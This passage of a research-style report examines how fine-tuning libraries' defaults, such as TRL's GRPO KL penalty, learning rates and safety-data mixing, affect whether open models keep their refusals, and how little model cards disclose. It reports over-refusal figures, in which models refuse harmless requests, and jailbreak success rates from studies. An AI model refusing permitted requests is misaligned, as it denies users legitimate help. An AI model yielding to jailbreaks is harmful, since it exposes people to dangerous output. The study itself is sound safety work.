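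Even with repeated runs, the safety result can depend on the measure used. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on GSM8K, the model became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful questions. For Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell over the five passes through the training data, while the share of requests the model complied with rose. *LSSF* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also reports that existing methods' refusal rates vary significantly between sets of harmful questions, especially with LoRA.

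These difficulties matter more for evaluating a method than for checking one model. Fraser and colleagues' results differed between seeds partly because some of the trained models really were more harmful than others. A user who wants to know whether a training run damaged their model can ask it the same questions before and after training, with random word choice switched off, and doesn't need to train it ten times.

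### Safety data and over-refusal

Adding safety examples to the training data avoids many of the technical problems of changing the weights. Its main drawback is over-refusal, which users are likely to notice sooner than a lost refusal. The commonly cited figure of 3% comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which rewrote 2,000 red-team questions from an Anthropic dataset as instructions and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate answers, most of them refusals. It then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and trained LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture with LoRA.

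Trained without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or roughly 2% to 5% of the total, made the models substantially less harmful. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed even with 2,000 safety examples. Accuracy fell from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

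Those benchmarks don't contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 such questions. Those examples made up 9% of its training data, only about two to four times the share that worked well. GR-SAP's default share is 10%. Its examples are different, so a similar share may not cause the same problem, but a maintainer would have to check.

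The LLaMA models in this experiment had no refusals to begin with, so they were learning a new behaviour from the safety data. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) started with two models that already refused some requests, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that sounded harmful with a helpful answer.

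They compared two ways of using the 500 examples, with the total loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

The second term trains the model to imitate the supplied answers. The third trains it to reproduce the original model's raw scores for each token on the same text, a form of distillation. Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1 turns each term on or off.

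| Use of the 500 examples, Mistral-7B | Harmful requests answered, compared with the original model | Harmless requests refused, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the supplied answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Match the original model's scores | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Imitation made Mistral far safer than it was before fine-tuning, but even with the 150 helpful examples, the model refused about half of the difficult harmless requests it used to answer. Task scores stayed similar when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both terms together, so a user who tested only the task could miss the change. They saw the same pattern with Llama.

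Distillation looks more suitable as a default because it keeps the model's behavior close to what it was before training. The user chose that model and presumably accepts its level of caution, so a library has more reason to preserve that level than to make the model stricter. Distillation needs the original model's scores on only 500 examples, which the library could compute once before training. But this result comes from one study, and no independent group has repeated it.

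The wording of the safety examples also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, mixed 256 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data with 1,024 from Alpaca and rewrote the refusals in several ways. Most of the original refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason. Some rewrites kept only the reason, and some of those named the requested act, for example by explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal.

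| Safety answers used to train Llama-3.1-8B | Complied with harmless questions that sound harmful | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Each cell shows results on two test sets. Training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful compliance on some tests. The pattern was the same for Mistral. A library that shipped safety examples could therefore avoid much of the over-refusal by wording the answers better, without adding any burden on the user.

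SafeTuneBed and many of the experiments in Li and colleagues' survey detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that declines by explaining why something is illegal might use none of these phrases and be wrongly counted as complying. Kim and Kim used another language model to grade the answers, which takes more time but can recognise this kind of refusal.

### Reasoning models

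Safety training can reduce usefulness more in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset whose answers include reasoning, reduced the model's average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%. Training on DirectRefusal, whose answers refuse almost immediately, reduced it by 30.91% but restored more of the model's safety. Two other reasoning models each lost about 15 points on a science test after training on DirectRefusal.

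The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but later work gives some reason to doubt this. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA can preserve general abilities and changes the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the main ones the model already uses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts to reduce the loss, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance.

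*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance compared with the model before safety training, and tries to avoid it with reinforcement learning. The model first learns from examples how to reason about safety, then trains on prompts of moderate difficulty with several rewards that a program can check. This is a separate training project, so a library couldn't add it to someone's SFT run without them noticing.

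These studies concern whole stages of safety training, so adding 3% safety data to an ordinary run would probably reduce usefulness much less. But they still show that one set of safety examples won't suit every model. A short refusal that works for an ordinary chat model could teach a reasoning model to answer without reasoning first.

### Is a modest default better than none?

A default can't stop people from deliberately removing safeguards, so the case for one rests on preventing accidental loss. TRL currently has no built-in protection against this, so a method that prevented half of the accidental damage would help many of its users, even if it failed against harmful data. Compared with no protection, two results are useful. Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests with a small average loss of accuracy, and distillation kept Mistral close to its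 original behaviour.

The objection is that users would take a default called "safety" to mean that someone had taken care of the problem. The billing company might then skip a test it would otherwise have run. In four of the 16 Safe LoRA comparisons, it would have ended up with a less safe model and trusted it more. On a base model, there might be no refusals to preserve, and a method like Antidote could make matters much worse.

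This objection is weaker if few people test their models now, because a default would then displace little testing and its false assurance would do less harm than it seems. A refusal check like the one sketched for TRL would reduce the false assurance but not the accuracy losses, which would affect users who never asked for protection.

On the current evidence, maintainers have good reason not to turn on Lisa, SaLoRA or Safe LoRA by default. Each has failed or done worse than ordinary training in at least one independent test that resembles normal use or in an attempt to reproduce the method. Distillation on a small set of safety examples is the most promising candidate, but it needs tests on more models and by other groups. The same doubts are a weaker reason to leave these methods out of the libraries altogether, because users who opt in can compare the results with an ordinary run.

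## How do ordinary training defaults affect safety?

A library that ships no safety-preserving method still influences how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning, because every run needs a learning rate, a batch size and a training objective, and most users keep the values from the library or a tutorial. Maintainers choose these defaults for speed, memory and accuracy, but some also change how often the finished model answers harmful requests. A well-documented example is the KL penalty in TRL's GRPO trainer, which TRL once enabled by default and later disabled by default.

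### How the GRPO penalty went from 0.04 to zero

According to Hugging Face, the GRPO trainer in TRL 0.14.0, from early 2025, set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04 by default. It also logged the KL divergence, so users could see how far their model had drifted from the reference model.

In TRL's GRPO trainer, $\beta$ sets the weight of a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The trainer loaded that model even for users who had set $\beta$ to zero and didn't need it. In February 2025, *GRPO* (ingambe, 2025), pull request 2806 to TRL, proposed not loading it in that case. Quentin Gallouédec, who had contributed the trainer, asked whether there was any reason to think the penalty was useless. Gallouédec thought it keeps a model from moving too far from its starting point, "ensuring stability, safety, and generalization".

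ingambe replied that the penalty wasn't useless, but that clipping also prevents abrupt changes. Gradient clipping caps the size of each update. Loss clipping removes the incentive to move far from the version of the model that wrote the current answers. TRL made only one update for each batch of answers, and ingambe argued that smaller updates might then be a better trade than keeping a second model in memory.

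The evidence for this was thin. The first test trained a half-billion-parameter model for 15 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, rewarding it for answers of about 20 characters. Gallouédec objected that a rising reward proved little and asked for a long run on a real task that also examined what the model wrote. ingambe didn't have the hardware for that and ran a short test on mathematics problems instead. Neither test measured refusals. Another maintainer, Edward Beeching, approved the change, saying it was useful when training data is limited and the model is unlikely to move far from its starting point. Gallouédec merged it on February 18.

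The merge didn't change anyone's results, since it only saved memory for people who had already set $\beta$ to zero. Later that month, a user reported that gradients had exploded in runs without the penalty and that a $\beta$ of 0.001 prevented this. By April, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned that zero "may be numerically unstable for long training runs", though the default was still 0.04.

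| TRL documentation | Default $\beta$ | What it says about zero |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 0.04 | Saves memory and time, but may be unstable in long runs |
| Version 0.22.1 | 0.0 | The penalty isn't essential, and leaving it out is common practice |
| June 2026 | 0.0 | The same, plus the savings in memory and time, with no warning about instability |

Hugging Face's documentation for TRL 0.22.1 cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as evidence that the KL penalty isn't essential, and cites *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to show that researchers commonly leave it out. These papers are about teaching models to reason, so they can show that a model scores well without the penalty, but not that it still refuses harmful requests. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also trains a base model, which refuses few requests to begin with, while TRL's sample GRPO script trains an instruct model.

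TRL set the default KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, to zero without adopting the tighter gradient clipping that ingambe had paired with it. ingambe's two tests capped the gradient at 0.2 and 0.1, while TRL's default cap is 1.0, the same as when the penalty was on. Loss clipping doesn't compensate either, because TRL still defaults to one update per batch of answers, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped loss then reduces to the unclipped one. TRL also now logs the KL divergence only when $\beta$ is above zero, so a user who keeps the default no longer sees how far the model has drifted.

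The new default also reached other tools. Axolotl runs GRPO through TRL, so its users inherit the zero unless their configuration sets another value. Unsloth also uses zero, and it used to force $\beta$ to zero for DAPO, a variant whose loss is now TRL's default, regardless of the user's setting. In November, Unsloth (2025) replaced that override with a warning to anyone who sets a different value. TRL had given the opposite warning in April 2025, about turning the penalty off.

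NVIDIA's NeMo RL, by contrast, kept the KL penalty in its sample GRPO configuration for mathematics in 2025, with a coefficient of 0.01. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also gives a reward formula for RLOO that still subtracts a KL penalty.

### How strong was the penalty?

The old penalty was weak against small changes. Differentiating TRL's loss shows that, for each token the model writes, training pushes the token's log-probability up or down in proportion to

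$$\hat{A}+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the answer's score relative to its group, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give the token. An answer one standard deviation above its group's average has $\hat{A}=1$. If the trained model is half as likely as the reference model to write a token, the bracket equals 1 and the penalty adds only 0.04, or 0.001 with DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001.

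The pull is much stronger when a token has become rare. Suppose the probability of starting a refusal is 0.5 in the reference model and 0.005 in the trained model. The bracket is then 99, and the old default would add about 4, which outweighs almost any reward. But the penalty applies only to text the model writes during training, so in a run on arithmetic even the old default would have protected refusals only indirectly, by limiting how far the weights moved overall.

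### How much memory does the zero save?

The reference copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes of memory. If the user is updating every weight, the rest of the job needs much more. A common mixed-precision set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The figures below use these assumptions and leave out the memory for activations and for generating answers.

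| Training method | Penalty off | Penalty on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 128 GB | 144 GB | 12.5% |
| LoRA, with a separate reference model | about 16 GB | about 32 GB | 100% |
| LoRA, with the adapter switched off to get the reference | about 16 GB | about 16 GB | almost none |

LoRA freezes the original weights, so the model in memory already contains the reference model. TRL switches the adapter off to compute the reference probabilities and then switches it back on, so turning on the penalty takes hardly any more memory.

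The penalty still takes time. Using the same arithmetic as earlier for DPO, the extra forward pass increases the computation in a LoRA training step by about half. It adds proportionally less to the whole run, since generating the answers is often the main bottleneck in this kind of training, according to Hugging Face.

Saving memory is therefore a reasonable argument for setting the penalty to zero by default when someone trains all the weights, but a poor one for LoRA. TRL could turn the penalty on only when the user attaches an adapter, but that would make the trainer harder to understand and would be worth doing only if the penalty helped.

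### Does turning the penalty off cost safety?

There is little direct evidence. GRPO users often train on tasks with answers a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, from Amazon, describes the safety effects of this approach as largely unexplored and notes a lack of theory and experiments on those effects under a KL constraint. According to its subtitle, such training maintains safety guardrails, but the paper sets out to study training with a KL constraint, which TRL leaves out by default.

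The closest controlled comparison comes from supervised training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models with six objectives, keeping the data, LoRA settings and learning rate the same. Two were ordinary SFT and SFT with a KL penalty. A third, ORPO, trains a model both to imitate good answers and to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, so it had safety information that SFT lacked. They stopped training at fixed amounts of text, from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, and then tried five simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

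The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged across all amounts of training. The margins of error range from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |

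Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the penalty substantially limits the growth of this vulnerability in longer runs, but their averages give little support for this. On school mathematics, the model trained with the penalty was easier to jailbreak than the SFT model, by more than the margins of error. On the other three tasks, the differences were too small to mean much. Their evidence comes mainly from the longest runs, where jailbreak success rates rose faster for SFT models than for models trained with the penalty.

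The penalty had a clearer effect on the model's personality. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions designed to detect narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After training on 400,000 or more tokens of mathematics, SFT models agreed with such traits more often than before, while models trained with the KL penalty showed no measurable change. This benefit is separate from whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for malware.

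It's unclear how much of this carries over to GRPO. The study used a KL coefficient of 0.001, one-fortieth of TRL's old default, so a stronger penalty might have protected safety better but reduced accuracy more. SFT also trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, while GRPO reinforces answers the model already gives, so GRPO may disturb the model's other behaviour less.

However, GRPO runs can be much longer. TRL's sample run takes about a day on eight GPUs. At the default settings, each step covers 64 answers of up to 256 tokens, or at most 16,384 tokens, so the run could pass the study's largest amount of training in about 50 steps. If the penalty matters mostly in long runs, as Vennemeyer and colleagues argue, its absence would be most noticeable in GRPO.

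Gallouédec's concern about safety was therefore plausible, and it remains largely untested. A small experiment could test it by training two copies of an instruct model with GRPO, one with a KL coefficient of 0 and the other with 0.04, and asking both the same harmful questions. TRL's maintainers changed the default without such a result, based on reasoning scores.

### Learning rate and batch size

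The evidence about supervised training settings is stronger. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss when models are fine-tuned on harmless data. They updated all the weights of aligned models and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. When a gentler setting slowed learning, they trained for more passes over the data, so the safer models weren't safer simply because they had learned less.

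The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer.

| Model and training data | Ordinary settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% |

Lower learning rates and larger batches both helped preserve safety. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the Llama model became less safe early on and didn't recover with more training. At a lower rate, further passes over the data reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.6% to 8.6%, while conversation scores stayed similar or improved.

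Kim and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights move. When they added random noise to an aligned model's weights, its refusals disappeared while its general usefulness declined only slowly. Refusals seem to depend on a narrower range of weights than ordinary answers do, so a large or erratic update can destroy them without lowering the score the user is watching.

All three models gave fewer acceptable answers to complicated but harmless prompts after tuned training than after ordinary training. The Llama model's rate fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so part of the gain in safety was probably over-refusal. Good settings also preserve plain refusals much better than they preserve resistance to jailbreaks. The tuned Llama model still gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful requests disguised as something innocent, compared with 58% after ordinary training.

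Settings are only part of the explanation. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, it gave no unsafe answers.

People use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it also helped with safety in the same experiments. After the Llama model was trained with LoRA adapters on Dolly, 3.7% of its answers were unsafe, a lower rate than with the tuned settings for full training. Acceptable answers to harmless prompts fell to 73.3%, so the model also over-refused somewhat.

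### Are the current defaults gentle enough?

For full fine-tuning, some defaults are close to the safer settings. The general trainer in Transformers has long defaulted to a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a high rate. TRL's SFT trainer replaced this default with $2\times10^{-5}$, the rate Kim and colleagues used in their weight-averaging experiments. A user who moves from the general trainer to TRL may therefore get a somewhat safer model without knowing it. TRL's GRPO trainer defaults to an even lower rate, $10^{-6}$, which may partly make up for the missing KL penalty.

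LoRA tutorials usually recommend higher learning rates. Unsloth's starter notebooks used $2\times10^{-4}$ in 2025, ten times the $2\times10^{-5}$ that Vennemeyer and colleagues used to train their adapters. LoRA generally needs higher rates than full training, so rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable. But experiments at $2\times10^{-5}$ could understate the safety loss for someone who follows a tutorial.

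A gentler default would avoid most of the obstacles that keep purpose-built safety methods out of libraries. It needs no harmful prompts, second model or new code, and it works with quantization and distributed training. The main drawback is longer training, because smaller updates may need more passes over the data. Doubling the passes in the earlier 17-minute example would cost another 83 cents.

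Choosing the value is harder. Kim and colleagues found their best settings by trying many combinations and measuring safety each time, which they call cost-inefficient. The best combination also differed enough between models and datasets that the tuned Phi model remained four times as likely to answer a harmful prompt as the tuned Llama model. A library can pick one cautious value, but users would judge it by how quickly the training loss falls, and the loss falls more slowly at a lower learning rate.

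### Weight averaging

Kim and colleagues also proposed averaging the model's weights during training. This required no safety data and reduced the unsafe share to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca, both lower than with the tuned settings. It also avoided most of the over-refusal. The Llama model still gave acceptable answers to 80.0% of the harmless prompts, almost the same as after ordinary training.

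The method keeps a running average of the weights, updated at each step $t$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{avg},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's current weights and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average to keep. At $\eta=0.25$ the method gave its best balance of safety and usefulness. At 0.4 the unsafe answers disappeared, but the conversation score fell from 4.3 to 3.3 out of 10.

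This formula doesn't explain such a large effect. With $\eta=0.25$, the starting weights make up 25% of the average after one step, 6% after two and about one part in a million after ten. If the trainer instead puts the average back into the model at every step, each update is just 25% smaller. Neither method would keep a model near its starting point for long. The experiments may have pulled the model towards its original weights more directly, which would fit the paper's stated aim of using the original model's knowledge. A library's maintainers would need to check the code before building a feature from the formula.

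TRL already ships a callback that averages weights to stabilize training, but users have to add it to the trainer themselves. The callback uses a method called BEMA, which corrects for the average's lag behind the newest weights. That lag slows learning, but it also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which should protect refusals. By correcting the lag, TRL's callback may remove some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues were looking for, so it would need testing before users relied on it for safety.

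A simpler version needs no callback. Kim and colleagues also blended the finished model with the original one, and found that giving the original half the weight reduced unsafe answers while usefulness stayed fairly steady. For a LoRA adapter, this takes a single change of scale:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W_0+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{2r}BA$$

Halving $\alpha$ after training has the same effect as averaging the original and fine-tuned models. The billing company could try several scales on one trained adapter and keep the largest at which the model still refused harmful requests. It would also have to check the billing answers, because Kim and colleagues ran this experiment with full fine-tuning rather than adapters, and an adapter at half scale may lose more than half of its improvement on the task.

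TRL has a callback that merges whole models rather than adapters, combining the model being trained with another one. Hugging Face moved the callback to TRL's experimental module in December 2025.

### Llama 2's system prompt

A safety default can also disappear because users dislike it. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's first message) that told the model to be helpful but avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Transformers inserted this prompt when a conversation had no system message. The same code formats training data, so the default could also add the safety instruction to every example in a fine-tuning run.

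In August 2023, Meta recommended no longer using the system prompt by default, after users complained that the model was refusing harmless questions. Transformers later made the prompt opt-in. The weights did not change, but anyone who had relied on the prompt being added automatically now had a model with no instruction to be careful.

Meta acted within weeks because users notice over-refusal. Users had no similar way to notice the possible safety benefit of the GRPO penalty. In the discussion of pull request 2806, only Gallouédec mentioned safety, and nobody proposed a way to measure it.

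## What are users told about safety loss, and what do they want?

Users can ask for ways to preserve a model's refusals only if they know that fine-tuning can remove them. The introductory pages for TRL, PEFT, Axolotl and Unsloth don't mention this risk.

### The first pages a new user reads

Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for TRL gives short scripts for SFT, GRPO, DPO and reward modelling. Its troubleshooting advice covers two problems, running out of memory and a loss that doesn't fall. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of PEFT shows how to attach an adapter, train it and upload it to the hub. Axolotl's *Quickstart* has a heading about testing the model, but the test is just a command that runs it. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning LLMs Guide* suggests "just chatting with the model", or holding back a fifth of the data as a test set.

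| Tool | Model in the example | Warning about lost refusals | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Qwen2.5-0.5B (base for SFT, instruct for GRPO and DPO) | None | None |
| PEFT | Llama-3.2-1B (base) | None | Scores on held-out data after each pass |
| Axolotl | Llama-3.2-1B (base) | None | Run the model; hold back 10% of the data |
| Unsloth | Llama 3.1 8B (instruct recommended) | None | Chat with the model; hold back 20% of the data |

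A warning would matter less in the examples that start from a base model, which has few refusals to lose. It would matter most in Unsloth's guide, because Unsloth recommends that beginners start with an instruct model and keep most default settings. Most of Unsloth's notebooks train on Alpaca, the harmless dataset that weakened Llama 2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

A beginner's first run would probably do less damage than that. Unsloth's sample settings stop training after 60 steps of eight examples each, so the model trains on 480 examples, or about 1% of Alpaca. Unsloth also starts beginners on LoRA with a 4-bit model, while Qi and colleagues updated all the weights. But for a full run, Unsloth recommends one to three passes over the data.

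Chatting with the model would catch lost refusals only if the user thought to make harmful requests. The billing company would naturally type questions about invoices. If the model fails on a share $p$ of harmful requests, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 complied with harmful requests at a rate of $p = 0.161$. At that rate, a user who sends 18 harmful requests has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. At $p = 0.05$, the user would need 59 requests for the same chance. Typing 18 requests takes a few minutes, so a user could find damage of that size by hand if the guide suggested looking for it.

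The most likely reason these pages have no warning is that the people who write them don't think of refusals as something a fine-tuning user needs to check. Compute, integration work and lost accuracy can't explain the omission, since adding a sentence involves none of them. Brevity might explain it on a quick-start page, which leaves out nearly everything, but Hugging Face also has a much longer guide to TRL's SFT trainer, and its explanatory sections cover packing, tool calling and image models without mentioning the subject. Hugging Face does discuss other side effects, listing "less forgetting of prior knowledge" among the benefits of PEFT's methods.

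### What published fine-tunes disclose

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can read its model card, which is its documentation page on the hub. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* advises beginners to include a section on limitations and bias, which the company's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". According to Hugging Face, filling in the parts on bias and risks requires a "sociotechnic", its name for someone who studies how technology and society interact, and the billing company is unlikely to employ one.

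Many users don't write a model card, because the library generates one. In qgallouedec's *Model Card for trainer_output*, TRL's generated text opens with the name of the base model, a statement that TRL trained the new model, and a script that asks the new model a question about time travel. davanstrien's *Model Card for lfm-test*, which describes a model tuned from an instruct version, opens the same way. TRL uploaded that card at step 12 of the run, before there was a finished model to test.

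The general trainer in Transformers also writes model cards. According to a hidden comment in the card for *tmp_trainer*, the card is based on the information the trainer had, and the user should "proofread and complete it". In an ordinary SFT run, that information includes no measure of refusals. If TRL had a refusal check, it could automatically add the scores from before and after training to the card.

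*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, an undated personal analysis, found that across the whole hub, the share of model cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years. Such a section might discuss only bias, so the share that covers refusals must be lower.

### A census of fine-tuned models

For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four popular models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 families. They chose the four from a January 2026 snapshot of language models with one to two billion parameters released since September 2024, ranked by how many other models people had built on them.

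A keyword filter kept the 1,298 cards that contained terms about fine-tuning or safety. An 8-billion-parameter language model then judged whether each card explicitly documented the training task, the method, the dataset and any safety-related intent or measures. Han and Takahashi did the same for fine-tunes of two larger models.

| Starting models | Fine-tunes collected | Cards kept | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety |
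|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 1–2B | 2,688 | 1,298 | 82% | 82% | 28% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 81% | 90% | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 89% | 92% | 50% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the cards kept. The filter also looked for safety terms, so it probably discarded few cards with a safety note. If so, only about 5% of the 2,688 small models had such a note.

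Even this overstates how often people disclose lost refusals. A card could count if it mentioned human oversight or said that the model's refusals had been removed on purpose. The judging criteria didn't include whether anyone had tested the model.

Han and Takahashi then picked 14 of the small models by hand for testing: 11 fine-tunes, two aligned originals and Llama's unaligned base version. They used 15 public benchmarks, with three language models voting on how to label each answer. The table shows how each fine-tune's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, differ from those of the aligned original. A negative number in the last column means the fine-tune refused more harmless requests than the original did.

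| Fine-tune | Safety note in the card | Safety | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, content safety | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, function calling | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama, code | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama, cyber threat assessment | Yes | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Llama, refusals removed | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama, API calls | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
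| Qwen, code | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, harmful data | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen, guardrail | Yes | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen, function calling | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The safety notes did not predict the results. The Llama model with the largest safety loss had been trained on a content-safety dataset, and its card said so. The Qwen coding model is the most worrying case for someone choosing from the hub, because it has an ordinary purpose, a large safety loss and no safety note. But its scores for general ability and cyber misuse also fell by more than 15 points, so the training may have damaged the model overall.

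Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for Llama, but that average includes the unaligned base version. For the seven fine-tunes alone, the average is 3.1 points. Most of that comes from the content-safety model, which may not have lost any safety. Its name doesn't include "Instruct", and its safety, cyber and general scores are close to the base version's, so its maker may have started from a model with few refusals. The average for the other six is about 1.3 points. The four Qwen fine-tunes became slightly safer on average, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 20 points.

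These averages don't show how common safety loss is on the hub. Han and Takahashi state that their sample isn't random and favours publicly documented fine-tunes, and they deliberately included unsafe models. They also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, much like the one Meta stopped recommending for Llama 2. That may be why the Llama model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points. Without such a prompt, some of the fine-tunes might have scored much worse.

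The paper is named after its method, a small adapter that strengthens refusals. Han and Takahashi compute it once from the original aligned model, which takes one or two minutes in their faster versions, and attach it to finished fine-tunes of the same model. On the Llama models, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points on average. On Qwen, the gains came with larger losses in general ability or more over-refusal. PEFT can load the adapter like any other, so a researcher could publish one on the hub without asking a library's maintainers to merge any code. Users would still need to know that they might want it. Han and Takahashi also warn that such adapters could be misused.

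### What do fine-tuners say they want?

Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether people who fine-tune open models check for lost refusals, or whether they would want a library to prevent the loss. The nearest evidence is a user study that Hugging Face ran while designing its model-card template.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports that "Bias, Risks and Limitations" ranked second among the model card sections participants said they look at first. It also ranked second in the order in which people write the sections, and participants named it the hardest or longest to write. In the responses reproduced in Hugging Face's *Appendix*, participants generally described model cards as covering training, uses, biases and limitations. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* lists risk information among the things the hub's users request most.

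People who answer questions about documentation probably care about it more than most users do, and a participant who looks for a section on risks may be thinking of bias or factual errors rather than safety loss. The study is also better evidence that users would welcome a warning than that they would accept a safety-preserving default, because a warning takes a minute to read, while the default might reduce the accuracy of every model they train.

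A July 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Fine tuning and it's effects on model safety*, illustrates how little people may have to report. The person who started it had read Qi and colleagues' paper and asked whether anyone had seen the same thing in business projects. Of the three replies, one argued that a model can't reject something it has never learned is wrong, and another recommended continually reteaching safety. The third described alignment breaking down through heavy prompting, without any fine-tuning, and recommended the writer's own tool, which checks whether a model's answers to the same question agree. Nobody gave refusal rates from before and after training. Three replies are too few to show what fine-tuners in general know or want.

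Maintainers can't easily fill this gap with usage data. According to Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*, Axolotl collects system information, model types and error rates unless the user opts out, and uses them to decide what to improve. A run that stops a model from refusing harmful requests can finish without an error, so it would look like a success in these data.

Researchers could usefully survey people who have recently tuned an instruct model, asking whether they tested its refusals and how much accuracy on their own task they would give up to preserve those refusals. The researchers could also offer to run the test, since people who have just seen their model comply with a request for malware may answer the question about accuracy differently from people considering it in the abstract.

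### The demand for fewer refusals

Demand for models that refuse less is much easier to see. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the AI news site Transformer that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 5% of the number of public models trained with TRL, though possibly none of the 6,500 were trained with it.

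The figure counts uploads, not users. One person can publish many versions of the same model in different sizes and formats, and many people can download each one. Fine-tunes that keep their original refusals have no comparable tag, so the hub's tags can't show how many people prefer each kind.

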